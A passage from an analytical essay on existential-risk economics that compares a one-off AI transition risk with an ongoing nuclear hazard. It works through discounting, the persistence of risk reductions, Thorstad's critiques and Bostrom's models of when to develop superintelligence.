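*High risk, low reward* notes that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify, because they can't see how the date of a benefit could affect its importance. For example, at a rate of 1% per year, someone in 1526 should have regarded one death in their own time as about as bad as 145 deaths in 2026 (author's own arithmetic).

The best argument on the other side is about people's relationships to each other rather than when they live. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, argue that Stern ignored "agent-relative ethics", a tradition they trace to David Hume. On this view, how much a person's welfare should matter to you depends partly on your relationship to them. Most people think parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and by extension people might put their own generation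 ahead of distant ones. Beckerman and Hepburn think this is probably close to public attitudes around the world.

This is a reasonable case for caring more about our grandchildren than about people in the year 3000, but a much weaker one for a constant ρ. People living 500 years from now are strangers to us, and people living 1,000 years from now are hardly more so. The weight we give them should therefore level off, whereas a constant rate of 1% keeps cutting it by nearly two-thirds every century.

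Some people also favour a positive ρ because the alternative seems too demanding. If every future life counts fully, and there could be enormously many, people alive today might have to give up a great deal. *High risk, low reward* suggests that a high level of existential risk would weaken this demand even without any pure time preference. A lasting 20% risk per century reduces the expected value of later years by about 0.22% per year (author's own arithmetic), because people may not live to see them.

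If ρ and λ are both zero, the future has infinite value and the sums no longer give useful answers. That is a problem with the sums and doesn't show that later people matter less. We can still rank two projects by how likely each is to lead to an endless future.

### What the future is worth

Suppose that each year of civilisation has the same value v and that the AI transition comes at the start. Humanity survives the transition with probability 1 − p. Adding up the weights of all later years gives the value of the future:

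(1 − p)v ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ+λ)t) dt = (1 − p)v/(ρ + λ)

With p at 10%, λ at 1 in 100,000 and no pure time preference, this is 90,000v, or the value of 90,000 years like the present one. A ρ of 1% reduces it to about 90v.

Removing the one-off risk would add

pv/(ρ + λ)

Ending the yearly hazard for ever would change the denominator from ρ + λ to ρ, and so add

(1 − p)v[1/ρ − 1/(ρ + λ)] = (1 − p)vλ/[ρ(ρ + λ)]

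Comparing the two gains, ending the hazard is worth more only if

λ/ρ > p/(1 − p)

The table gives both gains in years of present value, with p at 10% (author's own arithmetic).

| Pure time preference ρ | λ = 1 in 100,000: remove p | λ = 1 in 100,000: end λ | λ = 1 in 1,000: remove p | λ = 1 in 1,000: end λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 45,000 | 99 | 89,100 |
| 0.009% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 9,170 |
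| 0.1% | 99 | 8.9 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.9% | 11 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

With Ord's nuclear hazard of 1 in 100,000, ending the hazard is worth more than making AI safe only if ρ is below about 0.009% per year. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.9%. With Sandberg and Bostrom's 1 in 9,200, the highest of the nuclear estimates listed earlier, it is about 0.1%. Someone who discounts at 1% should therefore prefer making AI safe under all of those nuclear estimates, if p is 10%.

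A discount rate of ρ per year works like a horizon of roughly 1/ρ years, except that the weight on future years declines gradually rather than ending abruptly. A ρ of 0.009% corresponds to about 11,100 years, close to the crossover time of 10,500 years for the same two risks.

### When the reduction doesn't last

We have so far assumed that the hazard ends permanently, which would be hard for any nuclear policy to achieve because treaties expire, as New START did, and states that disarm can rearm. A project might instead remove the hazard for only N years, after which it would return to λ.

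There is a quick way to find what this is worth. Ending the hazard for ever is the same as removing it for N years and then, in year N, ending it for ever. In year N, that last step would be worth as much to people then as ending the hazard for ever is worth to us now. From today's point of view it counts for only e^(−ρN) as much. The first N years must therefore account for the remaining share, 1 − e^(−ρN), of the value of ending the hazard for ever. A temporary removal is worth more than removing p only if

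(1 − p)(1 − e^(−ρN))λ/ρ > p

As ρ approaches zero, this condition becomes (1 − p)Nλ > p. If p is 10% and N is 100 years, λ has to exceed about 0.11% per year, or 1 in 900. That is about ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate and 111 times Ord's, even though every future year counts fully and the horizon is unlimited.

This is because a constant hazard leaves humanity with the same expected lifespan, 1/λ, from any starting year. A hundred safe years therefore only postpone the danger by a hundred years. This adds 90 years to humanity's expected future, after allowing for the 10% chance that AI has already ended the world. Removing that 10% risk, p, adds a tenth of the whole expected future, or 10,000 years at Ord's hazard.

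The next table shows how long the removal must last to be worth as much as removing a p of 10% (author's own arithmetic).

| Yearly hazard λ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01% | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,100 years | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,110 years | 1,180 years | Never enough | Never enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 years | 112 years | 118 years | 162 years |

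A long horizon therefore favours work on the yearly hazard only if that work has a lasting effect. Work on a one-off risk has a lasting effect automatically, as long as the risk really comes only once.

Temporary protection and reducing the risk from the AI transition both become more valuable if the hazard will soon end anyway, perhaps because AI brings existential security. People who survived either danger would then have a very long future ahead of them. The comparison between the two projects therefore changes little. If the hazard lasts exactly 100 years and then vanishes, λ has to exceed 0.105%, instead of 0.11%, for removing the hazard to be worth more (author's own arithmetic, ignoring the value of the first century itself).

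Nobody is likely to remove either risk completely, so small reductions are also worth comparing. With ρ at zero, permanently cutting λ by 1% is worth nine times as much as cutting p from 10% to 9.9%, however small λ is. But the cut in λ would have to last about 11,800 years to match the cut in p at Ord's hazard, and about 20 billion years at a hazard of six in a trillion (author's own arithmetic).

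### The Simple Model

Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski studied a similar question about existential risk as a whole, in what *High risk, low reward* calls the Simple Model. It has a constant value v per century, a constant risk r per century, and no value after a catastrophe. The future is then worth

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this is only four centuries of value, and at 0.1% it is 999.

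Now suppose that people cut the risk in their own century by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Those who get through it have v/r of value to look forward to, counting this century. Multiplying the two gives a gain of

fr × v/r = fv

The initial level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger reduction is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the expected future is shorter when risk is higher. *High risk, low reward* points out that the gain from reducing this century's risk can never exceed the value of one century, which is large but hardly astronomical.

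If people measure reductions in percentage points instead, a high risk makes each point of reduction less valuable. Taking one point off this century's risk is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20%, and half a century when r is 2% (author's own arithmetic). Even lasting reductions can be worth little if the risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries, because the remaining risk is only 2% per century.

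This model suits nuclear war much better than AI. It keeps r the same in every century, so a high risk now means a short future, whereas a one-off risk raises the danger only in this century. If the one-off risk p is 10% and the nuclear risk is 0.1% per century, halving both for this century is worth about 50 centuries of value. Treating the total of 10.1% as a permanent r would reduce that estimate to half a century (author's own arithmetic).

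*High risk, low reward* compares two people with a 20% daily chance of dying. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and would have a long life afterwards, so they should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second faces it for a whole year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have. A one-off risk is like the weekend, provided that whatever follows is reasonably safe.

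### Cumulative risk and what one generation can change

Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people who put an enormous value on reducing existential risk have often made questionable assumptions. He published the final version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

One calculation he criticizes is Nick Bostrom's. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

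Thorstad replies that this reduction sounds tiny only because it refers to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. He adds that people today may be able to lower the risk in their own century but have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

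In the EA Forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that such a long future requires a very low risk, but he didn't think Bostrom had made a mistake. Bostrom's calculation requires only some chance that the risk will fall that far, whether or not the project he is valuing causes the fall. Ord thought a one-in-a-million chance would be enough and that the real chance was much higher. He noted that the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature.

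Ord seems right that the project needn't lower the risk in distant centuries, but how much it has to achieve in this century depends heavily on the chance he mentions. Suppose a civilisation that survives this century has a chance q of lasting a billion years. To raise the overall chance of lasting that long by 1 in 100 million, a project has to raise the chance of surviving this century by 1 in 100 million divided by q. That is one percentage point if q is one in a million, which would be a remarkable achievement, but only one in ten million if q is 10% (author's own arithmetic). So whether Bostrom's reduction is small depends almost entirely on how likely the risk is to fall.

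Over 10,000 years, most of the cumulative risk from nuclear war falls in years that nobody alive today can do much about. The crossover time shows when that cumulative risk exceeds the risk from AI, but it doesn't show whether people today can reduce it.

### Background risk

Thorstad also argues that people who estimate the value of work on one existential risk often leave out the others. His example is a study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that without such an extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a constant total risk from all causes. The table shows the cost of each extra year of life under one of their three estimates of biological risk.

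| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original calculation | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

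The best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100, so biosecurity looks more cost-effective than those charities under the original calculation and far less cost-effective under the others. Cutting the risk in every century instead of just one makes the spending only about five times as effective if the total risk is 20% per century, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from many of the later cuts. If the total risk is 1% per century, the spending becomes about a hundred times as effective.

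Background risk matters just as much in choosing between AI and nuclear war. Let b be the yearly hazard from everything else, which neither project affects. Later years then have a weight of e^(−(ρ+b+λ)t), so b works exactly like extra pure time preference. Ending the nuclear hazard for ever is worth more than removing p only if

λ/(ρ + b) > p/(1 − p)

The next table uses a p of 10%, Ord's nuclear hazard and no pure time preference. Its middle two rows are rough conversions of Ord's estimates for the next century into yearly hazards that never end (author's own arithmetic).

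| Other hazards that continue for ever | b per year | Gain from removing p | Gain from ending λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 years | Unlimited |
| Environmental damage and natural hazards | 0.002% | 3,300 years | 15,000 years |
| Everything except AI and nuclear war | 0.08% | 123 years | 14 years |
| A total risk of 20% per century | 0.22% | 45 years | 1.9 years |

Even someone who gives every future year full weight should therefore prefer making AI safe if the other continuing hazards total more than about 0.009% per year. Permanently ending a small hazard achieves little if a larger one will end the world first.

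Stern's 0.1% belongs in b only if it measures other dangers that will continue whatever happens with AI and nuclear weapons. Including it then makes removing p worth far more than ending Ord's nuclear hazard. If the 0.1% already includes AI and nuclear war, putting it in b alongside p and λ counts those two risks twice.

The last two rows of the table are probably too pessimistic. The bottom row counts the risk from the AI transition again in every century, and some of the other risks may also be temporary. Ord made a similar reply to Thorstad about biosecurity. He thought it was more contentious to assume that risk stays high than to assume, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie do, that humanity will last as long as a typical species. Another commenter asked why a lasting high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this question central to the disagreement. Uncertainty about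 the risk also raises humanity's expected lifespan, as with any unknown hazard. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone add more than a million years.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also relies on the chance that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance of reaching it after avoiding a given catastrophe, then avoiding that catastrophe is worth a hundredth of the astronomical value it would have if safety were guaranteed, which is still astronomical.

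That is a good reply to the claim that reducing existential risk has only modest value. But as Ord observed, much of the value in such estimates comes from very unlikely futures, and some people distrust decisions that depend on them. The reply also doesn't help much in choosing between AI and nuclear war, because a small chance of an enormous future makes preventing either catastrophe more valuable.

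Ord also objected to the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title. The title alludes to a chapter by the philosopher Derek Parfit about errors in everyday moral reasoning, whereas Thorstad mostly disputes assumptions about how risk and population will change. One of Thorstad's objections does concern something closer to a mathematical error, and Ord wished he had developed it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied separate estimates of the number of catastrophes and the number of future lives. But we should expect fewer future lives in a world with more catastrophes, so the two estimates can't be independent.

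### How growing value and persistence change the result

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends the Simple Model. He works in years instead of centuries, lets risk and value change over time, and varies how long a reduction in risk lasts, which he calls its persistence.

In his worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% per year for a century (20% in total) and then falls to 0.01% per year. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of present value. If the risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same action would be worth only about 2.5 years (author's own arithmetic). The action reduces the probability of extinction in those five years by the same amount in both cases, but in the first case a world that survives them can expect to last much longer.

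#### Growing value

The value of a year may also rise if people live better lives or settle other planets. Muñoz Morán calculates the value of cutting the risk by one part in 10,000 for 50 years. If the risk is high now and falls later, the cut is worth about 32 days when the value of a year is constant, and nine years when that value grows by its present amount each century. If value grows as the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 546,000 years. Growth adds much less if the risk stays constant at a high level, because people are less likely to survive to benefit from it. The three figures are then about two days, ten days and three years.

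These enormous differences have little effect on the choice between work on AI and temporary work on nuclear war. With a constant value per year, removing a yearly hazard of 0.11% for a hundred years is worth as much as removing a one-off risk p of 10%. If the value of a year instead grows steadily, by its present amount each century, that hazard falls only to 0.106% (author's own arithmetic), because the growth also makes the worlds saved from AI more valuable.

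The value of future years could also fall if the population shrinks. Thorstad's remaining objection is that people who value the future highly assume a huge population, while many demographers expect numbers to decline for centuries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, 30 billion births would take about 230 years. If the value of a year depends on how many people are born, such a decline has about the same effect as a ρ of 0.4% (author's own arithmetic). That would be enough to favour removing p over permanently ending Ord's nuclear hazard. Ord doubted that including the chance of such a decline would change estimates of the future's expected value much, because larger populations remain possible.

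#### Persistence

The table shows how much Muñoz Morán's one-in-10,000 cut in risk is worth, depending on how long it lasts, if the value of a year stays constant. The figures are his results converted into days.

| How long the cut lasts | Constant high risk | High risk that later falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
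| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

Making a short-lived reduction in risk last ten times as long makes it nearly ten times as valuable, but further extensions add less and less. If the risk stays high, the world is unlikely to last long enough to benefit from protection in later centuries, and if the risk falls, later protection has little danger left to reduce. With a hazard as low as Ord's, the benefit of extending protection would take tens of thousands of years to tail off.

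Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken a similar step a little later anyway. He doesn't test this hypothesis, but if it's right, it would greatly affect the choice between the two risks. Complete protection from nuclear war for 50 years would be worth more than removing a p of 10% only if λ exceeded 0.22% per year. At Sandberg and Bostrom's hazard, the protection would be worth more only if p were below about 0.5%, and at Ord's only if p were below about 0.05% (author's own arithmetic).

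The same doubt applies to work on AI if there is more than one transition, because a safety method that works only for the first would also reduce risk only temporarily.

A lasting reduction in the risk from nuclear weapons needs the cooperation of people who haven't been born. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. Each generation would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody can punish a later generation for taking risks. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per generation, a single careless generation that runs a one-in-ten risk takes on as much risk as that average allows for 100,000 generations.

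Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would require each generation to keep within its share of a fixed total budget of existential risk, with the shares shrinking over time. It would have to last far longer than any existing constitution.

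## When to take a one-off risk while a yearly hazard runs

If a successful AI transition would also end the danger from nuclear weapons, each year of delay adds another year of that danger. But delay also gives people more time to make the transition safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mentions a minimal model of this choice by Binder (2021), in which the best date is the one that maximizes humanity's chance of surviving both the nuclear danger and the transition.

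Let t be the year of the transition and p(t) its risk in that year, and assume that success brings the yearly hazard down to zero. Humanity must survive t years of the hazard and then the transition, so its chance of a long future is

e^(−λt)(1 − p(t))

Another year of delay lowers the first factor by a fraction λ. If safety work takes d off p during that year, the second factor rises from 1 − p to 1 − p + d, a proportional gain of d/(1 − p). Delay therefore improves the odds as long as

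d/(1 − p) > λ

If the one-off risk p is 20% and safety work lowers it by one percentage point a year, waiting a year raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%, so it is right to wait unless the yearly hazard λ is above 1.25%. The relative gain is the drop in p divided by 1 − p, which is never more than 1, so waiting is always right if safety work lowers p by more than λ in a year.

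Now suppose safety work lowers p by a constant proportion k each year, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−kt), where p₀ is the risk today. Then d is kp, and the gain and the cost of waiting are equal when

p = λ/(k + λ)

People should wait until p falls to this level and then go ahead. The wait is ln(p₀(k + λ)/λ)/k years, or zero if p is already low enough. The table gives some results (author's own arithmetic).

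| Yearly hazard λ | Safety progress k | Go ahead once p falls to | Wait if p starts at 50% | Wait if p starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 85 years | 69 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.0% | 39 years | 23 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 17 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 622 years | 461 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.1% | 170 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% | None | None |

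Slow progress in reducing the one-off risk makes a higher risk acceptable, because another year of waiting reduces it by less. Slow progress can also make the best wait much longer, because the risk takes more time to fall. With a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000 and a one-off risk that starts at 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 230 years, when the one-off risk falls by about 0.3% a year. If it falls by 0.1% a year or less, it is best to go ahead immediately.

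The exact date matters fairly little. In the table's second row, the best wait is 39 years, which gives humanity a 95.2% chance of a long future. Taking the risk ten years earlier or later lowers that chance by only about half a percentage point, while taking it today lowers it by 45 points (author's own arithmetic).

### How long a wait can pay

Even if delay could eventually make AI perfectly safe, it would not be worth waiting forever. Going ahead now gives a survival chance of 1 − p₀, and waiting t years gives at most e^(−λt). These are equal at the crossover time, −ln(1 − p₀)/λ, which is therefore the longest wait that could be worthwhile. If p₀ is 10% and λ is Ord's nuclear hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, the crossover time is about 10,500 years.

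Deciding year by year whether to wait can give the wrong answer if safety progress comes in bursts. Suppose p will stay at 10% for twenty years, and then a breakthrough will halve it. With λ at 1 in 1,000, each of those years of waiting seems only to add risk. But waiting all twenty gives a 93.1% chance of survival, compared with 90% for going ahead now (author's arithmetic).

If safety progress stops altogether and only AI can end the yearly hazard, going ahead is the better choice in the model, however dangerous AI still is. A constant hazard will end humanity sooner or later, so even a 90% risk is better than waiting. In an earlier example, a world that could become secure by some other route had a 91% chance of doing so before a catastrophe. For that world, an AI transition is worse than waiting if its risk will stay above 9%.

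The assumption that success ends the hazard also matters, though less than it seems. Suppose only half of the worlds that survive the transition become secure. With no limit on the horizon, the best date doesn't change, because the other half will eventually suffer a catastrophe no matter when the transition happens. Someone who cares only about the next century should wait longer. For them, with λ at 1 in 1,000 and k at 10%, the acceptable risk falls from 1% to about 0.5% (author's own arithmetic). If success never ended the hazard, delay would do no harm, and people should wait for as long as p keeps falling.

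### Governments that fear for themselves

A government that cares more about its own survival than about humanity's would replace λ with the yearly chance of its own destruction, which can be far higher.

If a government thinks it has a 1% chance of destruction each year and k is 10%, it should accept an AI risk of 9.1%. With Ord's estimate of the nuclear hazard, the acceptable risk for humanity as a whole is 0.01%, about 900 times lower. A selfish government can correctly use the chance of war as λ when judging its own interests, although doing so is a mistake when estimating existential risk.

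Safety research might then do harm by leading the government to take the risk sooner. Suppose p is 12% and the government is waiting for it to fall to 9.1%. If researchers publish a technique that lowers p to 8%, the government goes ahead at once, although 8% is still far too high for everyone else. Without the technique, the government would have gone ahead less than three years later at a risk of 9.1% (author's own arithmetic), so publishing it does harm only if a treaty, a rival or a change of leadership would have stopped the government in the meantime.

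### One year of safety work against one year of state risk

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built at the time would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He reasoned that Ord's 10% already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, and that without one the risk might be 90% or more. He also guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem, which would reduce the risk by one percentage point per year on average.

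For the cost of delay, McAleese used Ord's estimates of state risks for the next century:

- 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage
- 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural risks

Together these total about 0.003% per year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain from safety work. He concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could delay AI for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. Over that time, the risk would total about 3% (author's own arithmetic).

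McAleese guessed both AI figures in August 2022, when his example of a recent AI system was GPT-3. He calls them very uncertain but argues that they only need to be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is true of the state risks, since a gain ten times smaller would still be 30 times the loss.

Other one-off risks make it more dangerous to delay superintelligence. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. If these are independent, their combined risk is about 8%, nearly as much as his estimate for AI. A safe superintelligence might protect people from all of them, but only if it arrives first. Spread over the century, they raise the risk from delay to about 0.09% per year, so the gain from safety work is only 11 times that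 risk. If that gain were overestimated tenfold, the case for delay would nearly disappear.

Safety work also probably achieves less as researchers use up the easier ideas. If the risk started at 50% and safety work removed 2% of what remained each year (one percentage point in the first year), the best wait would be 287 years counting only the state risks, or 122 years counting the other one-off risks as well (author's own arithmetic).

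In deciding whether to delay AI, how much a year's delay changes each risk matters more than how large the risk is. Waiting may be justified if AI risk is small but falling quickly, and a large AI risk that nobody can reduce is no reason to wait. McAleese instead compares the sizes of the risks, suggesting that delay tends to help if AI risk is larger than the sum of the other risks and to do harm if it is smaller.

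The other one-off risks are also a reason to try to build AI before other dangerous technologies arrive. If AI comes first and goes well, humanity faces only the AI risk, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to get through the others as well. With an AI risk of 10% and a combined risk of 8% from the others, the total is 10% if AI comes first and about 18% if it comes last. But if each lost year of safety work adds one percentage point to the AI risk, bringing AI forward by more than about eight years cancels the benefit (author's own arithmetic).

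McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, slowing the development of engineered pathogens could let AI arrive first without taking any time away from AI safety work. But this policy requires a lot of cooperation between countries, which a war could easily destroy.

### Nuclear danger as a reason to hurry

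Some people who fear nuclear war draw the opposite conclusion and want AI as soon as possible. They argue that financial, environmental and political crises can all threaten civilisation by starting a nuclear war. For about 25 years after the Cold War, trade and growing links between national elites seemed to make such a war less likely, but Russia and China have since moved towards one-man rule. If human institutions can't keep the risk low for long, a superhuman AI with no national loyalties might govern better, and building one could be the only prudent choice despite the risk.

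Under the timing rule, going ahead now is right only if λ is at least kp/(1 − p). With p at 10% and k at 10%, λ has to be at least 1.1% per year, about a hundred times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, which is the highest of the nuclear estimates listed earlier. With k at 1%, λ has to be at least 0.11% per year, still ten times that estimate. At Ord's hazard, hurrying makes sense only if safety work lowers the AI risk by less than 0.009% of its value each year (author's own arithmetic).

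Someone who is mainly afraid of dying in a nuclear war has a much stronger case for hurrying, because the chance of that is far higher than λ. But that person is in the same position as the selfish government, and their fear is a poor guide to what is best for humanity.

Another argument for hurrying, based on the apparent absence of alien civilisations, is weak. A civilisation that destroyed itself in a nuclear war would fall silent, whereas an AI that had destroyed its makers could still spread through space, so the silence seems to suggest that nuclear war is the greater danger. But an AI that had served its makers well could also have helped them spread through space. The silence is therefore evidence against successful AI transitions as well as failed ones, and gives little reason to expect AI to rescue us.

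One critic of this view thought AI was probably the greater danger and would have gladly accepted ten more years of nuclear risk in return for more safety research. At Ord's hazard, those ten years would lower the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. With k at 10%, ten years of safety work would reduce p from 10% to 3.7% (this report's arithmetic).

### A calculation for people alive today

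Bostrom concludes that the wait should be much shorter, because he asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure both.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy as long as

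(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait for AI to become safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the transition (1 in 40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400, or 0.07%). If the transition happens in year t, the average person can expect to live for

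E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁

The first part counts the years before the transition. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if people go ahead once p falls to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost λ/(k + λ), with the ordinary death rate in place of the existential hazard. With k at 10%, the acceptable risk is 19%, so if the risk starts at 50%, people should wait 9.5 years. With Ord's nuclear hazard, the same safety progress gave a wait of 85 years (author's own arithmetic).

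#### Discounting and better lives

A discount rate, which might seem to favour getting the benefits of AI sooner, lengthens the wait in this model. It greatly reduces the value of the centuries that people stand to gain, but hardly affects the next few years, which they could lose. The acceptable risk becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k)

At Bostrom's middle rate of 3%, this is 16% instead of 19%, and the wait grows from 9.5 to 11.6 years.

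The effect can reverse if AI makes life much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. If life after the transition is twice as good, the same 3% rate shortens the wait from 9.3 to 6.7 years. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, a risk above 35% would not be worth taking, because waiting would give people a better chance of reaching that life (author's own arithmetic, with k at 10%).

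#### When to pause

In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study the real system and even use it to help them. Progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower. He sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and often finds that a pause of months or a few years is best once the system is built.

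He also considers what happens if nobody knows how risky the system is. The developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it doesn't, which is better than choosing a date in advance.

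The pauses are short because the death rate is high and because safety progress comes in a burst. If the remaining risk is 20%, people alive today should stop waiting once safety work removes less than 9.6% of the risk per year. If the goal is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival at Ord's nuclear hazard, they should keep waiting until safety work removes less than 0.004% of the risk per year (author's own arithmetic). For that goal, even the very slow progress at the end of Bostrom's schedule could be worth waiting for.

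A real pause may also improve safety less than these models assume. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong, including secret projects, military exemptions and a pause that never ends. Computers might keep improving while AI development stops, so that AI advances suddenly when work resumes. With k at 10%, a five-year pause would reduce a p of 10% to 6.1%, but a sudden advance that made the transition 65% riskier would cancel the gain (author's own arithmetic). Bostrom thinks a leading developer would avoid many of these problems by using part of its lead to take extra precautions, but such leads are currently only a few months long.

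### Whose survival counts

None of these calculations measures existential risk. Bostrom's yearly hazard of 2.5% is 2,500 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, but almost none of it threatens humanity as a whole, because other people are born as individuals die. His calculation also gives no value to people not yet alive, so human extinction counts as no worse than the deaths of everyone living today. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he originally planned to analyse existential risk too but left it for future work he might never do. He also advises readers not to focus too much on the specific numbers.

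Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to this focus on living people and to how the models measure their interests. Most people care about their children and what happens to humanity, not just about living as long as possible. Haggstrom thinks few would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. He argues that developers should at least get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and says this subject is missing from the paper he criticizes. He also fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

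Bostrom has answered similar criticism from readers. He doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, but says they could be one part of a more complicated view and so are worth studying separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. One reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even a modest concern for the future changes the answer a great deal.

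To see how much, let W be the value that someone places on humanity having a long future, measured in years of life for each person now alive. The best date for that person maximises

E(t) + We^(−λt)(1 − p(t))

The table uses a starting risk of 50%, a k of 10% and Ord's nuclear hazard (author's own arithmetic).

| Value placed on humanity's future | Go ahead once p falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
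| Nothing | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1,400 years of life per person | 8.7% | 17.5 years |
| 14,000 years of life per person | 0.85% | 41 years |
| Nothing else matters | 0.01% | 85 years |

Someone who values humanity's future as much as their own chance of a 1,400-year life should therefore wait almost twice as long as someone who ignores that future.

Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first seems worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out fairness and the possibility that each extra year matters less in a very long life. He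 added that killing people at random might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, even if the consequences were the same. But going ahead at a high risk is still sometimes best in his more complicated models. In his basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% each year, the best time to go ahead is when the risk is still 32%.

The same reader worried that the calculation might lead to endless delay. If the best wait is three years today, it might still be three years when people repeat the calculation next year, since the population will always have about 40 years left on average. This doesn't happen as long as safety work continues, because p will be lower next year and the remaining wait will be shorter. Bostrom acknowledges the danger that a real society could still keep putting off the decision.

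A more practical objection is that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would be a reason to wait longer. If the ordinary death rate fell by 90%, the best wait in his undiscounted model would rise from 9.5 to 34 years (author's own arithmetic).

### Faster growth and shorter exposure

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely if the yearly hazard depends on how advanced technology is. Humanity has to pass through the dangerous levels of technology to reach the safe ones, and moving faster means spending less time at each.

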